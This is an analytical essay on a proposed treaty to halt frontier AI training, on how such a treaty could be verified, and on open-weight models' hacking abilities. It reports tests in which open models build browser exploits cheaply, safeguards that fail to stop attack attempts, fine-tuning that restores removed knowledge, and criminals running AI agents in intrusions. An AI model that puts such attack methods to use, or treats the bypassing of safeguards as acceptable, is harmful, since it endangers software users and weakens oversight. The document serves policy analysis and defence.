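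The limit of 16 chips follows from the training thresholds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. The drafters assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, and a run that achieves 50% of that peak, so their figures are 7.3 days and two years. Inspectors would have to plan for the shorter times. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

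### Models that already exist

The drafters concede that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using" models that have already been released. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models, open and closed, had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. The drafters do think states can prevent large modifications, so they limit further training to 10^23 FLOP.

But a small modification can be enough for misuse. Training Kimi K3.1 Pro takes roughly 6.2 × 10^11 operations per token, so an attacker could train it on 16 billion tokens before reaching even the 10^22 threshold. The fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues used to restore biology knowledge took 300 million tokens. Training K3.1 Pro on that many tokens would take about a fiftieth of the operations the threshold allows, so the draft would let anyone do it without approval.

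The 16-chip rule would catch some of these attackers by accident, because it also limits memory. It covers any cluster whose AI chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, and K3's published files take up 1,560 GB, so anyone keeping the whole model in chip memory would have to use a monitored site. But a heavily compressed copy would fit under the limit, and inspectors at monitored sites would be looking for forbidden training rather than malicious users.

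The draft would do more to limit future open models. Without new training above 10^24 FLOP, developers could not produce a successor to K3.1 Pro by the usual means, and open models would stop catching up with closed ones. However, none of the draft's fifteen articles forbids a company from releasing the weights of a closed model it trained before the treaty took effect, though such a ban would be easy to add.

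Theft is harder to prevent, and a halt would make it more rewarding. Today a stolen model is out of date within months. If nobody could train a better one, a stolen model would stay at the frontier for years, and spies would have more time to steal it. The draft would also create new targets, since the technical body could demand copies of models trained under its supervision. Those copies would matter less than the older closed models because they would come from smaller training runs. The drafters recommend that AI companies improve their security as a preparatory step, but the treaty text sets no standard for it.

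The most serious difficulty is that, as the drafters themselves warn, states must control inference as well as training once a model exists that is dangerous or can do much of the work of AI research. Inspectors can check that nobody is training a new model much more easily than they can check what an existing one is doing. In August 2025, the drafters thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence.

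That judgement is now doubtful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI helps with the research. Anthropic's models are closed, but open ones trail by perhaps three to ten months. If an open model with similar research skills appears in 2027, a treaty that covers only training will be too late to achieve its purpose. The drafters expect that monitoring inference would by then be more expensive and perhaps impossible.

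### How concentrated the industry is

The case for controlling training is strongest at the chip factories. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, according to figures Scher and colleagues collected in 2025. Most AI chips come from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, so these shares will probably fall, but a secret factory for advanced chips is still very hard to imagine.

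Large data centres are also easy to find. A hundred thousand H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines for a site of that size are visible in ordinary satellite images. The drafters think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Few people and countries can build frontier models. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Moonshot's paper on Kimi K2 lists only 168 authors. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, which is second. The drafters expect that if those two stopped without binding other countries, another country would catch up in a couple of years.

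Chips that have already left the factory are less concentrated. The drafters believe smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. States would therefore have to search for old chips as well as count new ones, and the drafters propose starting with the largest clusters. The table shows how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the two thresholds at the drafters' faster speed, and when they expect authorities to have registered it.

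| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time a violator who started training on the first day would reach 10^24 FLOP. The schedule looks optimistic, because the treaty text gives states 120 days to declare all their covered clusters, and the authorities would need another year and a half or more to find the smallest undeclared ones.

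Some chips would escape the treaty's controls. If 1,000 chips, 1% of the lowest smuggling estimate, stayed hidden in one place, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. That would violate the treaty but pose little danger at present, because the resulting model would be weaker than several that are free to download. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the same chips would take more than three years. To finish it in 100 days, a secret project would need about 12,000 H100s, just above the size at which the drafters think intelligence services could find it.

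The treaty could therefore tolerate some leakage of chips, but only as long as dangerous abilities need large training runs.

### How fast the limit wears out

The drafters use an earlier estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of about six. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a much higher rate for developers catching up to a leader. The next table takes an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training compute today and shows how long it would take for that requirement to fall below each threshold.

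| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The row for 16 times comes from a commenter on the LessWrong post, who thought the cost of reaching a given benchmark score might fall by a factor of 16 to 26 each year but warned that such figures overestimate progress in algorithms. The two lower rates are therefore a better basis for a treaty. Even at those rates, a permitted training run could produce today's frontier abilities within a few years, unless something slows the gains.

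Distillation probably explains part of the high rates for followers. A company that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from all the operations used to train the stronger model, but the draft would count only those that adjust the new model's own weights. The technical body could keep distillation off its list of approved methods, but the list applies only above 10^22 FLOP. Distillation mostly passes on abilities the stronger model already has, so under a halt it would do more to bring existing abilities to cheaper hardware than to create new ones. It is therefore a much larger problem for preventing criminal misuse than for preventing superintelligence.

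In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another LessWrong user replied that secret projects must be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

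The news most undermines thresholds set at 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly that such a threshold alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended that governments regulate large developers' models starting at 10^25 FLOP. The draft treaty's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, so it would still cover a frontier Claude model unless the model was trained with less compute than that.

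The disclosure does shorten the draft's useful life. Suppose a frontier ability takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train today instead of 10^26. It would become possible under the draft's limit about a year and a half sooner if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 11 months sooner if it improves sixfold. A secret project to reproduce it would also need only about 2,300 H100s for 100 days, few enough that the drafters aren't sure anyone could find them.

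Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Kaplan was describing most of the models, not necessarily the strongest. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that newer methods have reduced the compute needed to match it to 10^26 FLOP. If so, the most dangerous abilities still require a large data centre. Treaty drafters would need to know whether Nesov is right, but outsiders can't tell because Anthropic hasn't published each model's training compute.

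Kaplan's data also show a weakness in a rival kind of limit. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss while their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities rose from 130 to 140. A limit on pretraining loss would miss that gain, which came from reinforcement learning. The draft treaty avoids this gap because it also counts the operations used in reinforcement learning. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including tests of what the finished model can do and how well it can evade monitoring. Such tests can guide a company that wants to be careful, but a treaty that relied on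 them would restrict a dangerous model only after it existed.

Some improvements in algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, which favours the treaty's drafters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Gains that developers measure on frontier models may therefore shrink under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Researchers who could run only small experiments might also miss the best ideas. Nobody has published data showing how much time this adds.

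In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is infeasible. They say that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that training one costs little for a state or a rich company. As the cost falls further, monitoring data centres becomes less practical, and governments that persist with nonproliferation must adopt ever harsher measures. Like the signatories of the industry's open letter, they also think that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences against attackers.

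Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the direction of the trend. The treaty's drafters, Scher and colleagues, describe it too, and write that if it continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. The two sides disagree about whether governments can slow the trend. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society gradually, so they see less reason to try. For someone who expects superintelligence soon, a limit that works for five years could be very valuable even if it can't last.

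### Limits on research

Finke agrees with the drafters that a cap on computing power would not by itself pause AI, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. The drafters would therefore restrict research too, covering better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

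Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, track their employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The drafters also want asylum for whistleblowers. These measures are more plausible than they sound while frontier research depends on a few thousand people, most of whom want legal, salaried jobs. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a different approach to building it might need only a few of them and ordinary computers.

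The drafters' precedents are mixed. A 1946 American law made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person had discovered it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1975, biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The drafters also cite American controls on encryption, which are an awkward precedent because the government largely abandoned them. They acknowledge that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

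Monitoring people will also become less effective as AI does more of the research. An AI agent has no job for inspectors to monitor, and asking it to report violations would be of little use. But it needs chips to run and to test its ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Tadepalli concludes that AI labour explains less than half of Anthropic's recent speed-up, compared with METR's figure of 80%, and that this result favours limits on computing for research.

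Under that formula, cutting research computing to a tenth while leaving labour unchanged would slow progress to about 35% of its former pace. Efficiency would grow a little under twofold a year instead of sixfold, and today's frontier abilities would take about seven years to fit under the draft's limit instead of 2.6. The formula is a rough guide at best, and nobody has tested it on so large a cut, but it suggests that controlling chips could do part of the job the drafters assign to interviews and auditors, with less intrusion into people's lives.

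The treaty would still have serious drawbacks. States would lose useful discoveries along with dangerous ones, and a ban on more efficient chips would keep the price of permitted AI up. Governments could misuse the power to decide what scientists may study and publish. The drafters admit this, but argue that a company or state with superintelligence would threaten freedom much more. Only people who already think superintelligence is near will find that argument convincing.

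### Checking what the chips are doing

Most of the methods for finding chips exist today, while many of those for checking their use do not.

| Method | What it would check | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Location of large sites | Available |
| Sales records, inspections and interviews | Smaller clusters | Available where a state cooperates |
| Cameras, seals and resident inspectors | That chips stay in place, or stay switched off | Routine in nuclear inspections |
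| Slow connections between chips | That a site can run models but not train large ones | Possible, but depends on current training methods |
| Repeating samples of declared work | That an operator's records are true | Proposed; no AI inspectorate uses it |
| Location tracking by firmware | Where chips are | Proposed; weak against states |
| Tamper-resistant controls on the chip | Use of chips from a distance | Two to five more years of work |

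The third method is mature. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. This method would be enough to show that a data centre is switched off, and the draft requires a shutdown wherever inspectors cannot otherwise be sure what the chips are doing. If the treaty took effect before better methods were ready, many companies could temporarily lose their AI services.

Restricting chips to slow connections would be a cheaper safeguard, because chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training but usually exchange less when running a model. Models as big as K3.1 Pro also need fast links to run well, so inspectors might have to allow fast links within groups of chips but only slow ones between groups. Better methods for training over slow connections would defeat this check, which is one reason the drafters want to forbid research on such methods.

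Companies have begun to disclose some of the information inspectors would need. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its computing power and announces plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems. In METR's assessment, however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it could help competitors. Companies would raise the same objection to treaty inspectors, and armies would object more strongly.

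Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log the chip-hours of each task for auditors to check. They think determined cheating could defeat their basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. This would be accurate enough to confirm that a company had moved half its chips from research to serving customers, but not accurate enough for the draft treaty. In a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents, 6% is 30,000 chips, which could pass 10^24 FLOP in under ten hours.

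### If a party cheats or leaves

The draft copies the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention but weakens it. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if every council member agreed to the inspection. With the United States and China as the only members, either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have its own intelligence services and all the information the technical body collects.

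A state that found a violation could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, an attack on the data centre. The drafters cite the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear plants as a precedent, though those strikes also ended the IAEA's checks on Iran's enriched uranium. No one is likely to bomb a data centre in the United States or China, the two countries most able to break the rules.

Keeping the chips in service also leaves little time to respond. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving such a treaty, so that the remaining members could react if an outsider started to build a frontier data centre. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built one. A member that already had the data centre would not need that time, so the draft requires 12 months' notice. It also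 requires the departing state to give up or permanently disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment before it leaves.

A country determined to leave might refuse. North Korea kept its nuclear programme when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not make it give the programme up. The drafters mention a stronger guarantee, in which the United States and China would install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips. They left it out of the treaty text because they wanted to ask for as little as possible.

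## Attacks that need little computing power, and the limits of controlling deployment

The draft treaty would let people keep running today's open models, and small clusters would need no permission. A defender of the treaty can reply that this matters little, because a model does nothing until it runs, and running it on a scale that could harm a whole society takes thousands of chips in data centres that governments can inspect. Cyberattacks are a good test of this reply because several institutes have measured how well open models attack computer systems and how much those attacks cost.

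### How well open models attack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models. It covers two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 narrow tasks, from novice problems to work for someone with more than ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of a closed model released four months before it.

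AISI then ran the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Each attempt on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These figures include failed attempts, and GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 on average. On the narrow tasks that both models always solved, which allow a fairer comparison, V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

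UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together later that month. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on the same network and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model has to build an exploit, a program that uses such a flaw to break into a system. The table adds the exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

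| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | ExploitBench score | Exploits at the most severe level, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24.4% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32.2% | 0 |
| Leading US closed models | 28.5 | 76.2% | 20 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, so the table overstates what a criminal would gain by choosing a closed model. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

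Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven. A low success rate matters less when an attacker can run the model repeatedly. If the true rate were 10%, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success and would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price. Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, though, and the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, early failures might alert someone who would then stop the attack.

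Z.AI released a stronger open model, GLM-5.3, in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares it with closed models for Epoch AI and finds a lag of 6-7 months. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) cites a US government estimate of about four months. Both figures are longer than the 93-day lag Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro on general tests in early December.

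How far GLM-5.3 trails frontier models depends on the kind of attack. AsiaOne reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's closed Mythos model. But the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete only 3 of 13 long, many-stage attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 thus seems closest to the frontier on single exploits, which also take the least computing power to attempt.

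Closed models are improving so quickly that even a lag of a few months makes a large difference in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by Lyptus Research, which measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. The length of attack tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, so at any given time the best open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could. All these tests predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so they may understate the abilities of the models people can download today.

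### A working exploit for $1,000

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on the current Firefox browser, which has some 200 million users. Mozilla's repairs to security flaws in Firefox become public before they reach users' computers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit during this interval for each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user could have lost files and stored passwords just by opening a malicious web page. Each exploit took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing.

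The $1,000 excludes the cost of preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 per exploit, and spending about as much on Chrome produced no working exploit. A beginner could not have obtained a Firefox exploit for $1,000 on the first day, but a group that had already paid for the preparation could repeat the attack cheaply. Mozilla has since fixed another flaw that the most recent attacks relied on, which should make new attacks harder.

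At $4 per chip-hour, $1,000 rents about 250 chip-hours, or five chips for two days. The draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. By this rough measure, that is enough computing power for three of these exploits every two days, and it would go undetected under a rule on large-scale use.

An exploit is only one step towards harm. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that the attacker would also have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that even if Anthropic's first Mythos model had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks, but not new kinds of attack. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by then, and little seemed to have happened.

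A run of critical flaws in widely used software was then disclosed, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by the earlier view but is now nervous about it. The disclosures are weak evidence against it because they show that people are finding more flaws, but not that criminals found them with open models. Criminals do use AI, however. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a group that targeted an estimated 62 organisations. Members of the group approved the AI's actions, so their time probably limited the number of attacks as much as chips did.

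### One success, or many copies

Limiting large-scale use can prevent more of the harm that requires many copies of a model running for a long time than of the harm that requires only one success.

| Harm | What it takes | Would limits on large-scale use help? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with designing a pathogen | A few useful answers, then a laboratory | No |
| A break-in at one important organisation | One successful attempt | No |
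| A criminal campaign against thousands of victims | Many attempts over weeks or months | Somewhat |
| Replacing much of a country's office staff | Huge numbers of copies, running all day | Yes |
| AI-run research on better AI | Thousands of copies, plus chips for experiments | Yes |

A rough calculation shows how different the last two are. Suppose someone runs 100,000 AI agents on Kimi K3.1 Pro, each producing 36 tokens a second. The model needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If the chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed, this takes between 3,700 and 15,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $360,000 to $1.4 million a day to rent. An operator who copies the model for free avoids the cost of training one but still has to pay for these chips.

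Large-scale use is also concentrated in a few countries. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Those two governments could therefore regulate most of that computing power, whether the models running on it are open or closed. The critics' argument about copying is weak for mass automation and AI-run research.

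The concentration may not last, and total computing capacity is growing in any case. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so 10,000 chips become a smaller share of the total each year and easier to overlook. Better algorithms will also let the same chips do more. The treaty's drafters thought intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, which is within the range needed for 100,000 agents. Since detection is only probable, a secret project of this size might already escape notice.

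Criminal campaigns fall in between. More computing power does improve attacks. In the Lyptus study, a closed OpenAI model could complete 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. But ten million tokens is a tenth of what AISI allowed for one attempt on its network, so a gang could make a great many attempts before its computing bill looked unusual.

### Duties on hosts and cloud companies

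Instead of inspecting every chip, governments could regulate the companies that most users of open models depend on. These companies store the weights, rent out chips, or run the models and sell the answers.

| Duty | Whom it would stop | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Websites remove a banned model | Casual users | Anyone who has a copy or knows someone who does |
| Cloud companies check who their customers are | Known criminals and anonymous renters | People who own chips or rent them abroad |
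| Companies that run open models watch for abuse | Customers whose requests look criminal | People who run the model themselves |
| Cloud companies report very large rentals | Private projects that need thousands of chips | Small attackers, and states with their own data centres |

These duties would affect a lot of use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American host Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. If hosts like Fireworks had to drop a model, most businesses that used it would probably switch to another model.

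Finding one attacker in that traffic is much harder. AISI capped each attempt on its simulated network at 100 million tokens, and Fireworks handles enough tokens in a day for 400,000 attempts of that size. The host would have to examine customers' requests to find an attack, because volume alone would not reveal it.

The Firefox experiment gives some idea of how well hosts now detect and stop misuse. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.AI, and none refused or intervened. The team had described the work as a security exercise, but it otherwise looked exactly like a real attack. Hosts with a legal duty to look for misuse might do better, but they would also block honest customers more often, because a company testing its own software makes much the same requests as an attacker.

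Requiring users to register could address this problem. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. A treaty could make hosts of open models do the same, so that a hospital's security team could use a powerful model but an anonymous customer could not. The rule would cover only rented copies. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI considered GLM-5.3 so capable that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Once Z.AI published the weights, anyone could run the model without registering.

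Customer checks could also depend on the size of the rental. A rule for customers who rent more than 1,000 chips would apply to few companies and would help against secret AI research. But to catch someone spending $1,000, a cloud company would have to check nearly everyone, including students. This is possible, since banks already check nearly all their customers, but criminals open bank accounts in other people's names and could rent chips the same way.

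### Pushing dangerous models to the margins

The Tech Policy Press commentator who compared banned models to goods on the dark web accepts that a ban would be imperfect. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, answers with a comparison to guns, arguing that many governments have banned them and made the public safer, even though opponents of gun control say that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them. MacCarthy also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects, much as Amodei does, that a US ban would stop only legitimate users.

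The comparison with guns works only in part, because a gun ban makes guns scarcer and more expensive for criminals too, while a banned model never becomes scarce. A ban does make the model less convenient, which might lead unskilled criminals to give up, but the people most likely to persist are also the most dangerous. The unskilled group may be fairly large, since Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers in Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2 within days of its release.

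To deal with facilities and customers abroad, MacCarthy proposes that the United States and China cooperate, as they already do against child abuse networks and online scam centres. MacCarthy would also require any model sold in the United States to pass safety tests, which would give American negotiators something to offer. If both countries enforced a ban on the same models, customers would probably have trouble renting enough chips elsewhere for large projects, given the two countries' combined share of the world's supply, but they could still easily rent five chips.

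People can also run models on their own hardware, which limits control over deployment under any agreement between governments. GLM-5.3 has a smaller version, Flash, with 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 160 GB, which fits on six gaming cards with some room to spare. The cards would cost about $15,000. jyn.dev's *A year to fix security*, a programmer's blog post, argues that almost anyone with some savings can therefore run a capable hacking model day and night. The blogger may be overrating Flash, since the Firefox experiment used the full model. But the only sales record police could follow would be for six gaming cards, which the owner might have bought for another purpose.

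### What a delay is worth

Where controls on deployment fail, a treaty can still affect how soon a dangerous ability becomes publicly available. AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time", because defenders with the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have similar models.

The best evidence for the value of this time comes from Anthropic's first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing rather than releasing the model to the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this account, but Mozilla's results support it. CryptoSlate's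 *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to better models and partly to Mozilla's improved techniques for using them, so access alone would have achieved less.

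Firefox was still vulnerable to GLM-5.3 that autumn, even though Mozilla had used its head start about as well as anyone could, because attackers could learn from each new repair. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to release, then releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3 produced its fastest exploit in only 12 hours. Extra months help defenders most if they use the time to change how they work as well as to fix old flaws.

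The calm that Lambert observed after GLM-5.3's release is hard to interpret for the same reason. People may have exaggerated the danger, or five months of repairs may have removed many of the easiest targets. A treaty that lengthened the lag would be worthwhile if the repairs explain the calm, but much less valuable if the danger was exaggerated.

Such a treaty could forbid companies to publish a model until a fixed time after closed models of similar ability had reached defenders. If this stretched the lag from 5.7 months to 17 while closed models kept improving at the rate that Lyptus found, open models would handle attack tasks about an eighth as long as the best closed models could, instead of half as long. The draft treaty would go further and stop most open models from catching up at all, but it would have to be strict about further training. According to Z.AI's model page, *GLM-5.3*,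 the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training, which more than doubled its scores on exploitation tests. Whether the draft's cap would have prevented this depends on how much computing power the later training took.

Filters on closed models may lengthen the lag too. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's models, which block most advanced hacking requests. This is a guess based on an accusation by a US official. If it is right, a developer that tightens its filters also slows down the companies that distil its models.

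A longer delay would hurt defenders who can't get closed models, unless programmes like Glasswing admitted many more of them. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, according to The Next Web.

A delay would also help some defenders much more than others. A critic of open release quoted by The Next Web points out that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Six more months might let Mozilla fix hundreds of flaws, while a hospital with ageing equipment might still be waiting for a budget. The extra months would help even less against biological weapons, because vaccines take so long to arrive.
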